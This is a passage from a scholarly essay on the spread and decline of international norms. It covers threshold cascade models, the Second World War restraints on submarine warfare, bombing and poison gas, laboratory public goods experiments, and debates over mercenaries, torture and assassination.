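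Let F(n) be the number of states whose threshold is n or lower. If n states have adopted the norm in one round, F(n) will have adopted it in the next, and the process stops when F(n) = n.

| Adopters now (n) | Adopters next round, thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | Adopters next round, thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 (stops) |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

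The average threshold is 4.5 in one group and 4.6 in the other, so the difference would be hard to detect in a survey of the ten governments. In the second group, if campaigners persuade any one of the nine waiting states, the other eight will follow, so the tipping point is two states out of ten. Other sets of thresholds would give a different tipping point, and nothing in the model makes one third of states especially likely.

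The outcome is also a poor guide to what governments want. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone has a threshold of one, meaning each will act once one other member has. All are eager, but nobody acts because nobody will go first. The state with threshold 9 in the example, by contrast, adopts the norm only because all the others have. It may have little attachment to the norm, and if some states leave, others can follow by the same process.

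Macy and Evtushenko then drop the assumption that people always act exactly at their threshold. If T is someone's threshold and L the current level of adoption, both as percentages of the group, the chance of acting in a given round is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

where a lower m means more randomness. In the stalled group of ten, L is 10 and two states have T = 20. With m = 0.2, one of the values Macy and Evtushenko use, each has about a 12 percent chance of adopting early in any round, and the chance that at least one does is about 22 percent. The lone adopter might also drop out, since the model allows that. Across many simulated groups, though, a little randomness made outcomes more predictable, because occasional early movers carried cascades across small gaps. The effect grows with the size of the group, so it should help less with states than with crowds.

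Even then, a forecaster would need to know the thresholds, and governments have reasons to conceal theirs or may not know them. The simple model also counts all states equally, but India may care far more about what Pakistan does with a weapon than about what Portugal does. And it treats thresholds as fixed, although norm entrepreneurs work mostly to lower them.

### Is the life cycle too tidy?

Critics often object that the life cycle is linear. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point, but they say much less about challenges to a norm after a cascade. For example, Sanders and Jenkins describe how conservative governments and advocacy groups now try to weaken women's international rights by revising the language of UN documents, long after nearly every country accepted that women should vote.

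Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, criticise Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle for including entrepreneurs only at the start. This is not quite fair, since Finnemore and Sikkink describe how the Red Cross went on teaching the new rules to soldiers and publicising violations after the first Geneva Convention. Orchard and Wiener are more convincing about opponents, because Finnemore and Sikkink discuss rival norms but seldom rival campaigns. Orchard and Wiener use Alan Bloomfield's term "antipreneurs" for those who organise to defend the existing order, as Russia has done against the responsibility to protect, a doctrine about protecting people from mass atrocities when their own government fails to.

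Krook and True (2012) raise a deeper objection in *Rethinking the life cycles of international norms*. They argue that a norm's content keeps changing as it spreads, but researchers treat it as a finished thing that states either accept or reject. In 1995, all 189 states at a UN conference in Beijing endorsed both gender balance in decision-making and "gender mainstreaming", the practice of considering how every policy affects women and men. More than 100 countries have since introduced quotas for female candidates, government offices for women or similar measures. But the effects have varied widely, and people now often present the two norms as alternatives.

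Krook and True think such norms spread because they are vague enough to suit different governments. Finnemore and Sikkink report the opposite hypothesis, that clear and specific norms are more effective. Both could be right if vagueness makes a norm easier to agree to but harder to enforce. That trade-off would be bad for a weapons ban, because each government could sign it and keep the weapons it wanted.

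### Local adaptation and disputes over meaning

Amitav Acharya argues in *How Ideas Spread* (2004) that local actors usually reshape a foreign norm to fit what they already believe, a process he calls localisation. He objects to accounts in which outsiders teach good norms to locals they see as backward. The idea of localisation comes from historians of Southeast Asia, who found that its rulers borrowed Hindu ideas of kingship to raise their own authority while keeping older beliefs about a ruler's spiritual energy. Localisation is more likely when existing norms are strong, when respected insiders promote the new norm, and when they can remove parts of it without losing its core.

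Acharya tests this on two proposals put to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. The first, "cooperative security", adapted the European idea of "common security". ASEAN accepted it, began formal security dialogues and took a central role in a new security body for the wider Asia-Pacific. The second, "flexible engagement", would have loosened the rule that members do not interfere in one another's internal affairs. That rule was central to the group's identity, and the proposal produced only some weak policy instruments.

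Two proposals in one region are a small test of Acharya's conditions, but researchers can check those conditions before they know the outcome. The conditions also help explain the suffrage case, where giving the vote to propertied women in Norway and to older women in Britain looks like adapting the norm locally to suit the parties in power. A simple count of adopters would miss these variations.

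Antje Wiener goes further, arguing that a norm's meaning is always open to dispute, even while the norm shapes behaviour. Orchard and Wiener distinguish disputes over application, in which people accept a norm but disagree about whether it covers a case, from disputes over validity, in which they reject the norm itself. After a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008, its government restricted foreign aid. Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, suggested that the UN Security Council use the responsibility to protect to authorise aid without the government's consent. Ed Luck, the UN's adviser on the doctrine, called that a misapplication. Both men supported the norm but disagreed about whether it covered this case. Kouchner was following a French view, dating from the 1980s, that protection should not be limited to particular kinds of emergency.

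Wiener regards such arguments as healthy and has written that "only a contested norm can ever be a good norm". She argues that people are more likely to see a rule as legitimate if they have had regular chances to challenge it. However, a norm can become more legitimate without more states obeying it.

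## Gas, submarines and bombing: three prohibitions in the Second World War

Between the world wars, governments condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, air raids on civilians and the use of poison gas. The Second World War tested all three norms at once. Within weeks, Germany was sinking merchant ships without warning. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities for months, then bombed them on an enormous scale. Neither used gas against the other on the battlefield.

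The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1997) used this contrast in *Which Norms Matter?* to test whether stronger norms produce more restraint. He measured each norm's strength separately from how well states obeyed it during the war, then compared the two.

### Submarines

Britain lived on imports and had lost many ships to German submarines in the First World War, so it wanted to ban submarines. France and Japan refused, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 regulated their use instead. The rule, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025), forbade any warship to sink a merchant ship "without having first placed passengers, crew, and ship's papers in a place of safety". The only exceptions were ships that persistently refused to stop or that resisted a search. A protocol confirmed the rule in 1936, and by the writer Thomas Sanger's count, 35 countries signed it, including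 Germany. Sanger calls the rule totally impractical, because a submarine is most vulnerable on the surface.

On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The submarine's captain told his superiors that he had mistaken the liner for an armed merchant cruiser, a legitimate target. As Sanger recounts, he sank two more British ships on the same patrol and followed the protocol both times. The German government denied responsibility and told its captains to leave passenger liners alone. But by mid-October they could attack most other enemy merchant ships without warning, and in August 1940 Germany declared a total blockade of Britain. It justified this by arguing that Britain had made its merchant ships part of the war effort by arming them and telling them to report submarines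 by radio. Britain kept to the rule until Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, then let its submarines sink ships on sight in the waters between Norway and Denmark.

The United States adopted unrestricted submarine warfare a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, without waiting for provocation at sea. At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, sent the order "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare". HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan* points out that this reversed a principle of American foreign policy as old as the country, the right of civilian ships to cross the seas unmolested.

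Another admiral, Edward Kalbfus, had recommended such a campaign in a memorandum in March 1941, before the attack, but the Navy's General Board rejected it. Wisecup (2010), reviewing a history of the decision, reports that Stark kept the document. Stark knew that the State Department would never consent, so he decided not to raise the matter before the war and wrote to Admiral Thomas Hart, commander of the Asiatic Fleet, to make his intentions clear. Stark met President Roosevelt briefly before sending the order, but according to the Naval Submarine League there is no evidence that they discussed the policy. A few naval officers may therefore have set aside a treaty commitment without any decision by the country's political leaders.

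According to *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt 2009), American submarines sank 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totalling nearly 4.8 million tons. Japan had begun the war with about 6.3 million. Some 27,000 Japanese merchant sailors died, and the blockade contributed to widespread hunger. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written authorisation for the campaign, but the Navy never declared it lawful. When the Navy reissued its rules of naval warfare in April 1944, they still bound submarines to the 1930 treaty.

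This caused difficulties at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, the former commander of Germany's submarines. The prosecution had his order telling captains not to rescue survivors. The Robert H. Jackson Center recounts that Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, got permission to send written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the US Pacific Fleet, and put the answers in evidence in July 1946. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Kranzbühler also argued, in a speech in Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*, that the real disagreement was over which ships the protocol protected.

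The tribunal accepted some of this and did not hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships. According to CIMSEC's *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*, it did find that he had violated the protocol, in part by sinking neutral ships in zones that Germany had declared closed. The judges upheld the rule but added no time to his ten-year sentence for breaking it, partly because their own side had done the same. Scholars still disagree about whether the norm survived the war.

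### Bombing

The written limits on bombing were much weaker. In 1923 a commission of lawyers in The Hague drafted rules that prohibited air raids meant to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military objectives, but no government ratified them. German aircraft bombed the Spanish town of Guernica in 1937, and Japan bombed Chinese cities. When war began in Europe, Roosevelt appealed to both sides not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same.

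Germany bombed Warsaw heavily that month and argued that the city was defended, so it was a lawful target. In the west, both sides held back until May 1940. On 14 May German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and the next day the British cabinet allowed the Royal Air Force (RAF) to attack oil and railway targets in the Ruhr, where bombing was bound to kill civilians. In late August German crews dropped bombs on central London, apparently by mistake. The RAF raided Berlin the following night, and Hitler presented the Blitz, which began two weeks later, as retaliation. By February 1942 the RAF had orders to focus its attacks on the morale of German civilians.

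### Gas

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using poison gas in war but not making or storing it. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, notes that most countries reserved the right to use gas against any power that violated the ban. In practice they were promising only not to use gas first. Italy broke that promise in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had not ratified the protocol, used gas in China.

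None of the main powers used gas against another in Europe. Germany did use gas to murder prisoners in its extermination camps, but the protocol covered gas only as a weapon of war. In 1940, when Britain expected an invasion, the head of its army proposed spraying gas on German troops as they landed. Some officers were appalled, and one general wrote that they would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill wanted to go ahead if the Germans came, so the norm might have failed that summer. In 1942 he publicly warned Germany that Britain would retaliate with gas if it used gas against Soviet troops.

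Accidents tested this restraint too. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari, and the gas killed sailors and townspeople. The Allies kept the cargo secret and neither side escalated, whereas the stray bombs on London three years earlier had helped to end restraint in bombing.

### Legro's test

Legro measures a norm's robustness in three ways. Specificity is how clearly the rule defines what it forbids, which is close to norm precision. Durability is how long the rule has been in effect and how well it has withstood violations. Concordance is how widely governments affirm it in treaties and diplomacy. By 1939 the record looked roughly like this:

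| | Submarines | Gas | Bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Told a captain what to do before sinking a ship | Banned all use, allowed possession | Turned on the vague idea of a "military objective" |
| Durability | Germany broke earlier rules in the First World War; governments restated them in 1930 and 1936 | Both sides used gas from 1915; Italy used it again after the 1925 ban | Little history of restraint |
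| Concordance | All the main naval powers had accepted it | The United States and Japan had not ratified | No treaty in force |

The submarine rule collapsed first, although on these measures it was at least as robust as the ban on gas, and the limits on bombing were clearly the weakest. From these measures, one would expect states to have dropped the limits on bombing first and kept the submarine rule at least as long as the ban on gas.

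Legro finds that each military's organisational culture, meaning its shared beliefs about the right way to fight, predicts the outcome better. He reconstructs these beliefs largely from pre-war doctrine, plans and exercises. The German navy had trained its submariners to attack convoys, and they pressed for fewer restrictions from the first weeks. British admirals saw submarines as support for the battle fleet and had little interest in using them against trade. The RAF had justified being a separate service by promising to win wars through bombing the enemy's industry and morale, while the German air force spent much of its effort on supporting the army. Legro therefore expects Britain to have been keener than Germany to escalate in the air, and he finds that it was. Armies on both sides disliked gas, which slowed an advance and did not fit the kind of war they wanted to fight.

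Military culture could influence a decision well before a cabinet made it. Officers who saw no use for a weapon bought little of it, made few plans for it and tended to treat an enemy's apparent violation as an accident. Norms still matter in this explanation, because military culture itself consists largely of norms that officers share.

The American submarine campaign fits this explanation badly. According to Wisecup, instructors had taught American captains to be cautious and to train against fast warships, and many captains believed an enemy could hunt them down as pirates if they torpedoed merchant ships without warning. Holwitt quotes one captain, Dick Voge, who found the order of December 1941 as startling as the Japanese attack, because he and his colleagues had prepared for "an orthodox, an ethical war". If training reveals culture, the US Navy should have kept the rule for at least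 a while. One could reply that the Navy had more than one culture. Thomas Hart, who received Stark's letter in 1941, had headed the Navy's submarine section in 1919 and argued then that cutting Japan's sea communications was the quickest way to defeat it, according to another article from the Naval Submarine League. But if researchers can choose afterwards which faction represented a navy's culture, the theory becomes much easier to confirm.

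### Deterrence and military usefulness

A simpler explanation is that governments used whatever worked and held back when they feared retaliation. This easily accounts for the American decision, because Japan depended on shipping for its oil and could do little comparable damage to American trade.

It explains the other cases less well. Germany entered the war with only a few dozen submarines, too few to starve Britain, and sinking civilian ships without warning risked bringing in the United States, as it had in 1917. Britain began bombing German industry in 1940, when its air force was weaker than Germany's and German bombers would soon be flying from bases in France, much closer to London than the RAF's bases were to Berlin. The bombing also achieved little at first. A government study in 1941 found that only about one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had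 come within five miles of it. A coldly calculating government would probably have tried to prolong the truce in the air.

Deterrence explains restraint most convincingly in the case of gas. Both sides in Europe had gas and threatened to retaliate if it was used, and Germany's cities were increasingly exposed to Allied bombers. But Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that fear of retaliation cannot explain why the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and where, they say, there was no threat of retaliation. This may be an overstatement, since until May 1945 Allied leaders had to consider whether using gas in the Pacific would provoke its use in Europe. Germany's surrender removed that worry, but the United States still did not use gas in the roughly three months of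 war that remained. Price adds that other restraints were weakening by then. Roosevelt, who had firmly opposed gas, was dead, and racist propaganda had made its use against the Japanese more acceptable to the American public.

Price and Tannenwald also ask why the threat of retaliation with gas deterred governments more than other threats did. Governments bombed cities even though they knew their own would be firebombed in return. If they feared gas more than fire, something had already led them to see gas as different from other weapons.

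They make a related objection to explanations based on military unpreparedness, which also applies to Legro's. Armies were unready for gas partly because law and public opinion had discouraged them from treating it as an ordinary weapon, so the norm may have shaped the culture. Price cites evidence that Germany gave gas a low priority partly because of legal restraints. The objection seems plausible, and if it is right, treating norms and culture as rival explanations understates the influence of norms. However, the submarine rule also shaped American training, and the Navy still abandoned it in an afternoon. The difference may be that a submarine built to sink warships can sink merchant ships the next day, whereas an army can't fight with gas until it has stocks of it, protective equipment and trained troops.

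### How gas came to be stigmatised

Richard Price calls his method genealogy, after Nietzsche. He looks for the accidents and arguments that gave rise to a moral rule, without assuming that the rule follows from the nature of what it forbids. He argues that gas did not become taboo simply because it is horrible.

At the Hague conference of 1899, delegates agreed to ban shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No such shells existed yet, and Price and Tannenwald report that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. The American delegation rejected the ban. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, a method the wording about shells did not cover, and argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces. Both sides were soon using gas, and many people expected it to become a permanent part of war (NDU Press, 2020).

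After the First World War, the makers of gas helped discredit it. The chemical industry in Britain and the United States wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated what future gas attacks could do. Opponents of gas warfare spread the same frightening predictions, and nobody contradicted either group until it was too late. At the Washington naval conference of 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban. Delegates accepted it because it seemed only to repeat earlier bans and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The resulting treaty never came into force, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

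Each ban thus drew its authority from an earlier one that few had taken seriously. Non-use then became an argument against using the weapons. Price quotes US Senate hearings about Iraq's chemical attacks at which someone remarked that even Hitler had not used such weapons, though no one present knew why he hadn't.

The stigma also had limits. The 1899 ban applied only between countries that had accepted it, and Price and Tannenwald connect this with a European belief that "civilised" nations owed one another more restraint than they owed others. Italy defended its conduct in Ethiopia by claiming that the country was not worthy of the rank of a civilised nation. This belief helps explain why the ban could fail in Africa and China but hold in Europe, a difference that none of Legro's three measures captures.

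Submarines are a useful comparison because people condemned them as barbaric in the same war. In *New Technologies and Norms of War* (2020), Jennifer Erickson argues that only the attempts to ban gas succeeded because wartime rhetoric and long domestic campaigns after the war kept public fear of gas alive, while no comparable fear of submarines lasted. An earlier version of the paper, *New Weapons and Norms of War*, put more weight on Germany's demonstration that submarines were useful and that existing rules fitted them poorly. Both explanations may be right, but if usefulness decided the matter, campaigners could have done little about submarines even by frightening the public.

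The form of the rules may also matter. The American Legion (2013) observes that any use of gas, even against soldiers, caused controversy, whereas other weapons attracted special revulsion only when used in certain ways, such as against civilians. "No gas" is a focal point, like "no mines", because anyone can tell when a country has broken the rule. The submarine rule was specific too, but it depended on what counted as a merchant ship, and the limits on bombing depended on what counted as a military objective. Each side could therefore abandon restraint gradually and present each step as a dispute over how the rule applied.

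### How much three cases can settle

Legro's comparison refutes the claim that a specific, durable and widely affirmed rule will hold in a major war, because the submarine rule had all three qualities and still collapsed. The comparison cannot show that these qualities make no difference, since the rule might have collapsed even sooner without them.

Three cases are also too few to choose between the explanations for gas. Armies disliked gas, governments feared retaliation, the public abhorred it and the ban was simple. Each of these is a reason to expect restraint, and all four were present in Europe. Treating countries separately gives more comparisons, such as the German and British navies in 1939, but these are not independent, because each side was reacting to the other. The result also depends on how a researcher judges a norm's strength. One who counted public revulsion might rank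 the gas norm strongest, and norm strength would then correctly predict which rule was best kept.

Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar concluded from a statistical analysis of a larger sample that a strong norm explains the decline in chemical weapons use between states better than deterrence does. A reply, *Gas, Norms, and Statistics: The Jury is Still Out*, found that their study used inaccurate data and neglected alternative explanations.

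## How an established norm disappears

By 1942 Germany, Britain and the United States had all sunk merchant ships without warning, although all three had accepted a rule against it. Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, include that rule and the norm against hiring mercenaries among their examples of norms in decline.

Panke and Petersohn's explanation begins where Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle ends, with a norm that most states accept. Then a state breaks it. This happens to most norms and need not harm them, because other states may punish the violator and so confirm the rule. If nobody does, other states learn that they can break the rule without penalty. Some do, and each further violation is harder to treat as an exception. The norm is gone when people no longer describe the new practice as a violation. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in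 the Fire*, point out that Panke and Petersohn do not investigate this last step in their case studies. The omission matters because this step distinguishes a dead norm from one that states often break.

The cause here is the second-order free-rider problem, in which each state that values the norm would rather let others punish the first violator. In *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, Lesch (2023) therefore places Panke and Petersohn among the rationalists, who think violations set precedents and are likely to weaken a norm that has no formal enforcement.

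On this account, a norm can disappear without a rival taking its place. States may stop enforcing a rule and come to regard the behaviour it prohibited as permitted. In other cases, a contrary norm replaces the old one. *A Rational-constructivist Explanation for the Evolution and Decline of the Norm*, a study of mercenaries, describes some leaders at the end of the twentieth century as adopting a new norm that made hired soldiers legitimate again.

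Norms also disappear at different speeds. The US Navy abandoned the submarine rule in an afternoon, while governments took decades to get used to private military companies. Norms probably collapse fastest during a war, when a state that follows the rule may suffer for it within weeks.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Economists have produced a similar decline in experiments. In a typical public goods game, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. Every token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018), in *Normative Foundations of Human Cooperation*, report that contributions in such games start fairly high and often fall to very low levels by the end.

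That finding concerns only behaviour, but Fehr and Schurtenberger (2018), in *The dynamics of norm formation and norm decay*, also tracked how much players thought group members ought to contribute. A norm demanding high contributions emerged quickly, but many players broke it when they could not punish free-riders. In a 2019 version of the paper, they add that these violations were associated with further violations, a steady fall in the standard itself and a loss of agreement about what it was. When players could punish one another, violations were rare from the start and the norm held.

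This is the best evidence for Panke and Petersohn's mechanism, because it measures the norm separately from compliance with it.

Fehr and Schurtenberger explain the decline with a simple formula. Let c be a player's contribution, c\* the smallest contribution that the norm allows and x the player's earnings. The player's satisfaction u is

u = x − γ(c\* − c)² if c is less than c\*

u = x otherwise

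where γ (gamma) measures how much falling short bothers the player. They argue that the norm in these games is one of conditional cooperation, which requires people to contribute at least as much as the others do on average. So c\* depends on what a player expects from the rest of the group.

A player who falls s tokens short saves 0.6s and suffers discomfort of γs². The best shortfall is the point where the saving from one more token equals the added discomfort, 0.6 = 2γs, which gives

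s = 0.6 / 2γ

If γ is 0.15 for everyone, each player contributes two tokens less than the average they expect from the others. If violators also lose f tokens for every token they fall short, the shortfall becomes (0.6 − f) / 2γ. Suppose all four players expect an average of 12 tokens in the first round and the previous round's average in each later round.

| Round | Contribution with no penalty | With a penalty of 0.3 per token | With a penalty of 0.6 per token |
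|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a norm can stop influencing behavior even though nobody rejects it. All four players accept throughout that they should match the others. Each contributes slightly less than that and is disappointed by the rest, and after six rounds nobody contributes anything. A penalty that is too small only slows the decline.

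When experimenters put people into new groups and restart the game, contributions start high again before falling, so the players had not lost their willingness to cooperate in the earlier game. Punishment is expensive, and for roughly the first ten rounds it leaves groups no better off, or worse off, than groups without it. Free-riders sometimes punish cooperators, much more in some cultures than in others. A threat of punishment also works less well if it seems to serve the punisher's own interests, which is likely to be a problem for a powerful state enforcing a norm.

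Violating one norm may also affect others. In *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, Goerg, Himmler and König (2024) used laboratory and field experiments to find conditions under which people who see someone break one norm then break a different one.

Laboratory groups differ from states in ways that probably exaggerate the decline in cooperation. The players are usually anonymous and unable to talk to each other, and cooperation rises strongly when they can talk before playing. Governments talk constantly and can ask a court or committee whether a state has broken a rule.

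### Precise rules in a changing world

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, use six case studies to ask why some challenges abolish a norm and others only limit it. States frequently try to renegotiate a norm if it belongs to an international organisation or a negotiated regime, but break it if there is no such forum. In either case, the challengers' chances depend on their strength relative to the norm's defenders.

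If the challengers are stronger, the result depends on how precise the norm is and whether the wider environment is stable. In the table, plain type marks Panke and Petersohn's findings, and italics mark where their reasoning is extended to the other two combinations.

| | Stable environment | Changing environment |
|---|---|---|
| Precise norm | *States cannot easily reinterpret the norm, but have less reason to abolish it* | The norm dies |
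| Vague norm | States reinterpret the norm so that it covers fewer cases | *States can keep stretching the norm, until its meaning becomes doubtful* |

A precise rule arguably leaves no room for adjustment. Once merchant ships carried guns and radios, a submarine captain could no longer obey the 1930 rule without great danger, and no interpretation of its wording would have helped him. A vaguer rule, such as one requiring "due regard" for the crew, might have survived because it demanded less.

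It is harder to tell whether the norm against using mercenaries has disappeared. European rulers once routinely hired foreign soldiers. Citizen armies replaced them, and by the early twentieth century most leaders accepted that a state should fight with its own people. After foreign mercenaries fought in several African wars of the 1960s and 1970s, governments wrote a definition into a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A person must meet all six of its conditions to count as a mercenary. He must, for example, take a direct part in the fighting, be motivated by private gain, earn far more than ordinary soldiers of similar rank, and be neither a citizen nor a resident of any country in the conflict. Lawyers consider this definition very easy to escape.

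In the 1990s the South African company Executive Outcomes fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone. It closed at the end of the decade, and for some years companies that sold combat largely disappeared, while those that sold protection stayed in business. After 2003 the United States hired thousands of armed contractors to guard convoys, bases and diplomats in Iraq. *United States, PMSCs and the State Monopoly on Violence* (Krahmann 2013) describes the United States as leading the way towards a change in norms by using private military and security companies (PMSCs). In 2008 seventeen states endorsed the Montreux Document, which sets out how existing law applies to these companies but does not ban them.

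The environment had changed. The end of the Cold War left many soldiers out of work, and both weak governments and occupying armies wanted to hire them. The norm had a precise legal version and a much vaguer moral one. States have not abolished or reinterpreted the legal definition of a mercenary, but have hired people who fall outside it, such as American guards working for the American side in Iraq. Governments narrowed the moral norm against fighting for money by distinguishing guards from fighters. Panke and Petersohn found this result for vague norms in stable settings, but here it happened in a changing one.

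Russia's treatment of the Wagner Group suggests that some of the norm against mercenaries survives. Wagner fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, and for years the Kremlin denied any connection with it. After the group mutinied in June 2023, President Putin said that the state had fully funded it, but he called its men patriots. Governments that hire foreign fighters still avoid the word "mercenary", which is decent evidence that they expect others to object.

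### The American debate on torture

*Norm regress* (McKeown 2007) emphasises what officials say, whereas Panke and Petersohn emphasise what states do. McKeown argues that leading members of the Bush administration were "norm revisionists", who used methods like those of norm entrepreneurs to weaken the norm against torture. They presented torture as a necessary tool in the war on terror, and many Americans came to see it as acceptable. McKeown calls the result a crisis of legitimacy for the norm within the United States. He thought the rest of the world still largely accepted the ban, but that further torture by liberal states could cause a similar crisis internationally. This is roughly the norm life cycle in reverse, with persuasion at home followed by a possible cascade abroad.

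The American norm against torture had seemed secure. According to *How Norms Die* (Kutz, 2014), torture had disappeared from American interrogations in the decades before 2001 because Congress had made it a crime, the armed forces trained interrogators to avoid it, and interrogators took pride in getting information without it. Many officials also believed that American torture would endanger American prisoners of war. The Clinton administration did send captives to allies that were willing to torture them, but it first collected assurances of good treatment. Kutz sees even this pretence as a sign that the norm had taken hold at home.

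After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the Department of Defense had two psychologists turn a course that taught American soldiers to resist torture into methods for interrogating prisoners. One method was waterboarding, which makes the prisoner feel that he is drowning. Some of the methods spread to Guantánamo and then to Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Justice Department lawyers wrote memoranda to protect interrogators from prosecution. Between 2002 and 2007 American personnel abused hundreds of detainees but waterboarded only a handful.

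Kutz describes how discussion changes as a norm decays. When a norm is internalised, certain options never come up. Decay starts when officials begin to discuss them. Officials then stop treating the act as simply wrong and start weighing its benefits, and after that they treat the norm as an obstacle to get around. In the last stage, nobody invokes the norm even for show. Kutz gives the small example of Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state who closed the government's code-breaking office in 1929 because "Gentlemen do not read each other's mail". Later officials merely tried not to get caught. But even this norm has not reached the last stage, since in 2013, after reports that the Americans had tapped her phone, Angela Merkel protested that spying among friends was not acceptable.

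By the same standard, the ban on torture did not die in the United States. The memoranda show officials treating the law as an obstacle, but President Bush said publicly in 2005, "We do not torture." He ended the programme in 2007, and President Obama banned such methods in one of his first acts in office. In 2015 Congress restricted all government interrogators to the techniques in an army manual. Donald Trump promised during his first campaign to bring back waterboarding, but in 2017 he deferred to his defence secretary, James Mattis, who opposed it.

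This history is hard to reconcile with the theory that unpunished violations multiply. Apart from a few low-ranking soldiers at Abu Ghraib, nobody in the armed forces or the CIA faced criminal punishment for abusing prisoners. If impunity were enough to start a cascade, the programme should have grown.

The case that the norm against torture has decayed rests largely on public opinion. Kutz cites a November 2001 poll in which 66 percent of Americans could not imagine a situation in which they would support torturing terrorism suspects. By 2011, 53 percent supported torturing such suspects at least occasionally. Some of the change may come from differences in the questions' wording, but later polls also found that no more than about a third of Americans opposed torture in all cases. A response in Ethics & International Affairs (2014) identifies these polls as Kutz's best evidence that the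 norm is probably dead.

Polls in one country are weak evidence of the state of an international norm, however. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that McKeown relied too much on the apathy of the American public and had no good measure of how other states reacted. Lesch provides some of the missing international evidence. The UN Committee against Torture found that both Israel and the United States had violated the ban in the name of counterterrorism. In 2008, after disputes with both governments, it issued a general comment reaffirming that the ban is absolute and specifying what it covers, so the violations led to a clearer written rule. But a committee of experts can reaffirm a norm that governments are abandoning, so Lesch's evidence is stronger on what the norm means than on how firmly states accept it.

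Carpenter thinks McKeown is right that openly rejecting a norm differs from breaking it and denying having done so. She wondered whether human rights groups were wrong to press the Obama administration to explain its policy on killing terrorism suspects. The administration might respond by claiming a right to kill them, which could harm the norm more than a policy it was unwilling to discuss.

In the United States, the norm against assassination is a better candidate for a norm that has died than the norm against torture. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel condemned Israel's targeted killings on television. Sixteen months later an American drone killed a suspected al-Qaeda member in Yemen, and the State Department said the two policies were different. By 2014 the United States had carried out about 390 drone strikes in Pakistan, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism,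 and John Brennan, one of the programme's main architects, had defended it as ethical in a public speech. Kutz concludes that a broad prohibition among policymakers had become a broad permission.

Even so, the norm against assassination has come back before. The Republic of Venice planned or attempted about two hundred assassinations between 1415 and 1525. European rulers gave up assassination in the seventeenth century, partly because strong states with large armies gained little from a method that suited weak ones. In the 1960s the CIA tried to kill Fidel Castro, and after a congressional investigation President Ford banned political assassination in 1976. American officials took the ban seriously enough that in 1986 they worried about how to describe the bombing raid that targeted Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi.

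### What counts as death

Recoveries of this kind are central to Percy and Sandholtz's argument. They re-examine four norms that other scholars had called dead or dying, and find that states modified them, replaced them or no longer had a use for them. They define a norm as dead when it ceases "to exist in any form", which they say happens only when the whole area of life it governs vanishes. Norms usually survive a challenge because each belongs to a larger structure of rules. The ban on torture, for example, is connected to the laws of war, domestic criminal law and the idea of human dignity, and a government that weakens one of these leaves the others in place.

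Each of the four norms provides evidence for both sides.

| Norm | Signs of death | Signs of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Against hiring mercenaries | Governments openly hire armed companies | Governments avoid the word and prefer to call the companies guards |
| Against sinking merchant ships without warning | Both sides did it throughout the Second World War | The Nuremberg tribunal still upheld the rule |
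| Against torture | American officials authorised it and escaped punishment | The programme ended and a UN committee reaffirmed the ban |
| For declaring war formally | States have almost stopped doing so | States that use force in self-defence are supposed to report it to the UN Security Council |

The dispute over mercenaries, submarines and declarations of war is mostly about what counts as the death of a norm. Both sides accept that governments hire armed companies and that states fight without declaring war. Panke and Petersohn ask whether people still regard the behaviour as a violation, while Percy and Sandholtz ask whether anything remains of the norm. By the second standard almost no norm can die, because one can nearly always find a later rule that resembles the old one. The rule on merchant ships may have survived in law after 1941, but it gave no protection to a Japanese merchant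 sailor. Panke and Petersohn's definition is more useful to him and to anyone deciding whether to rely on a norm.

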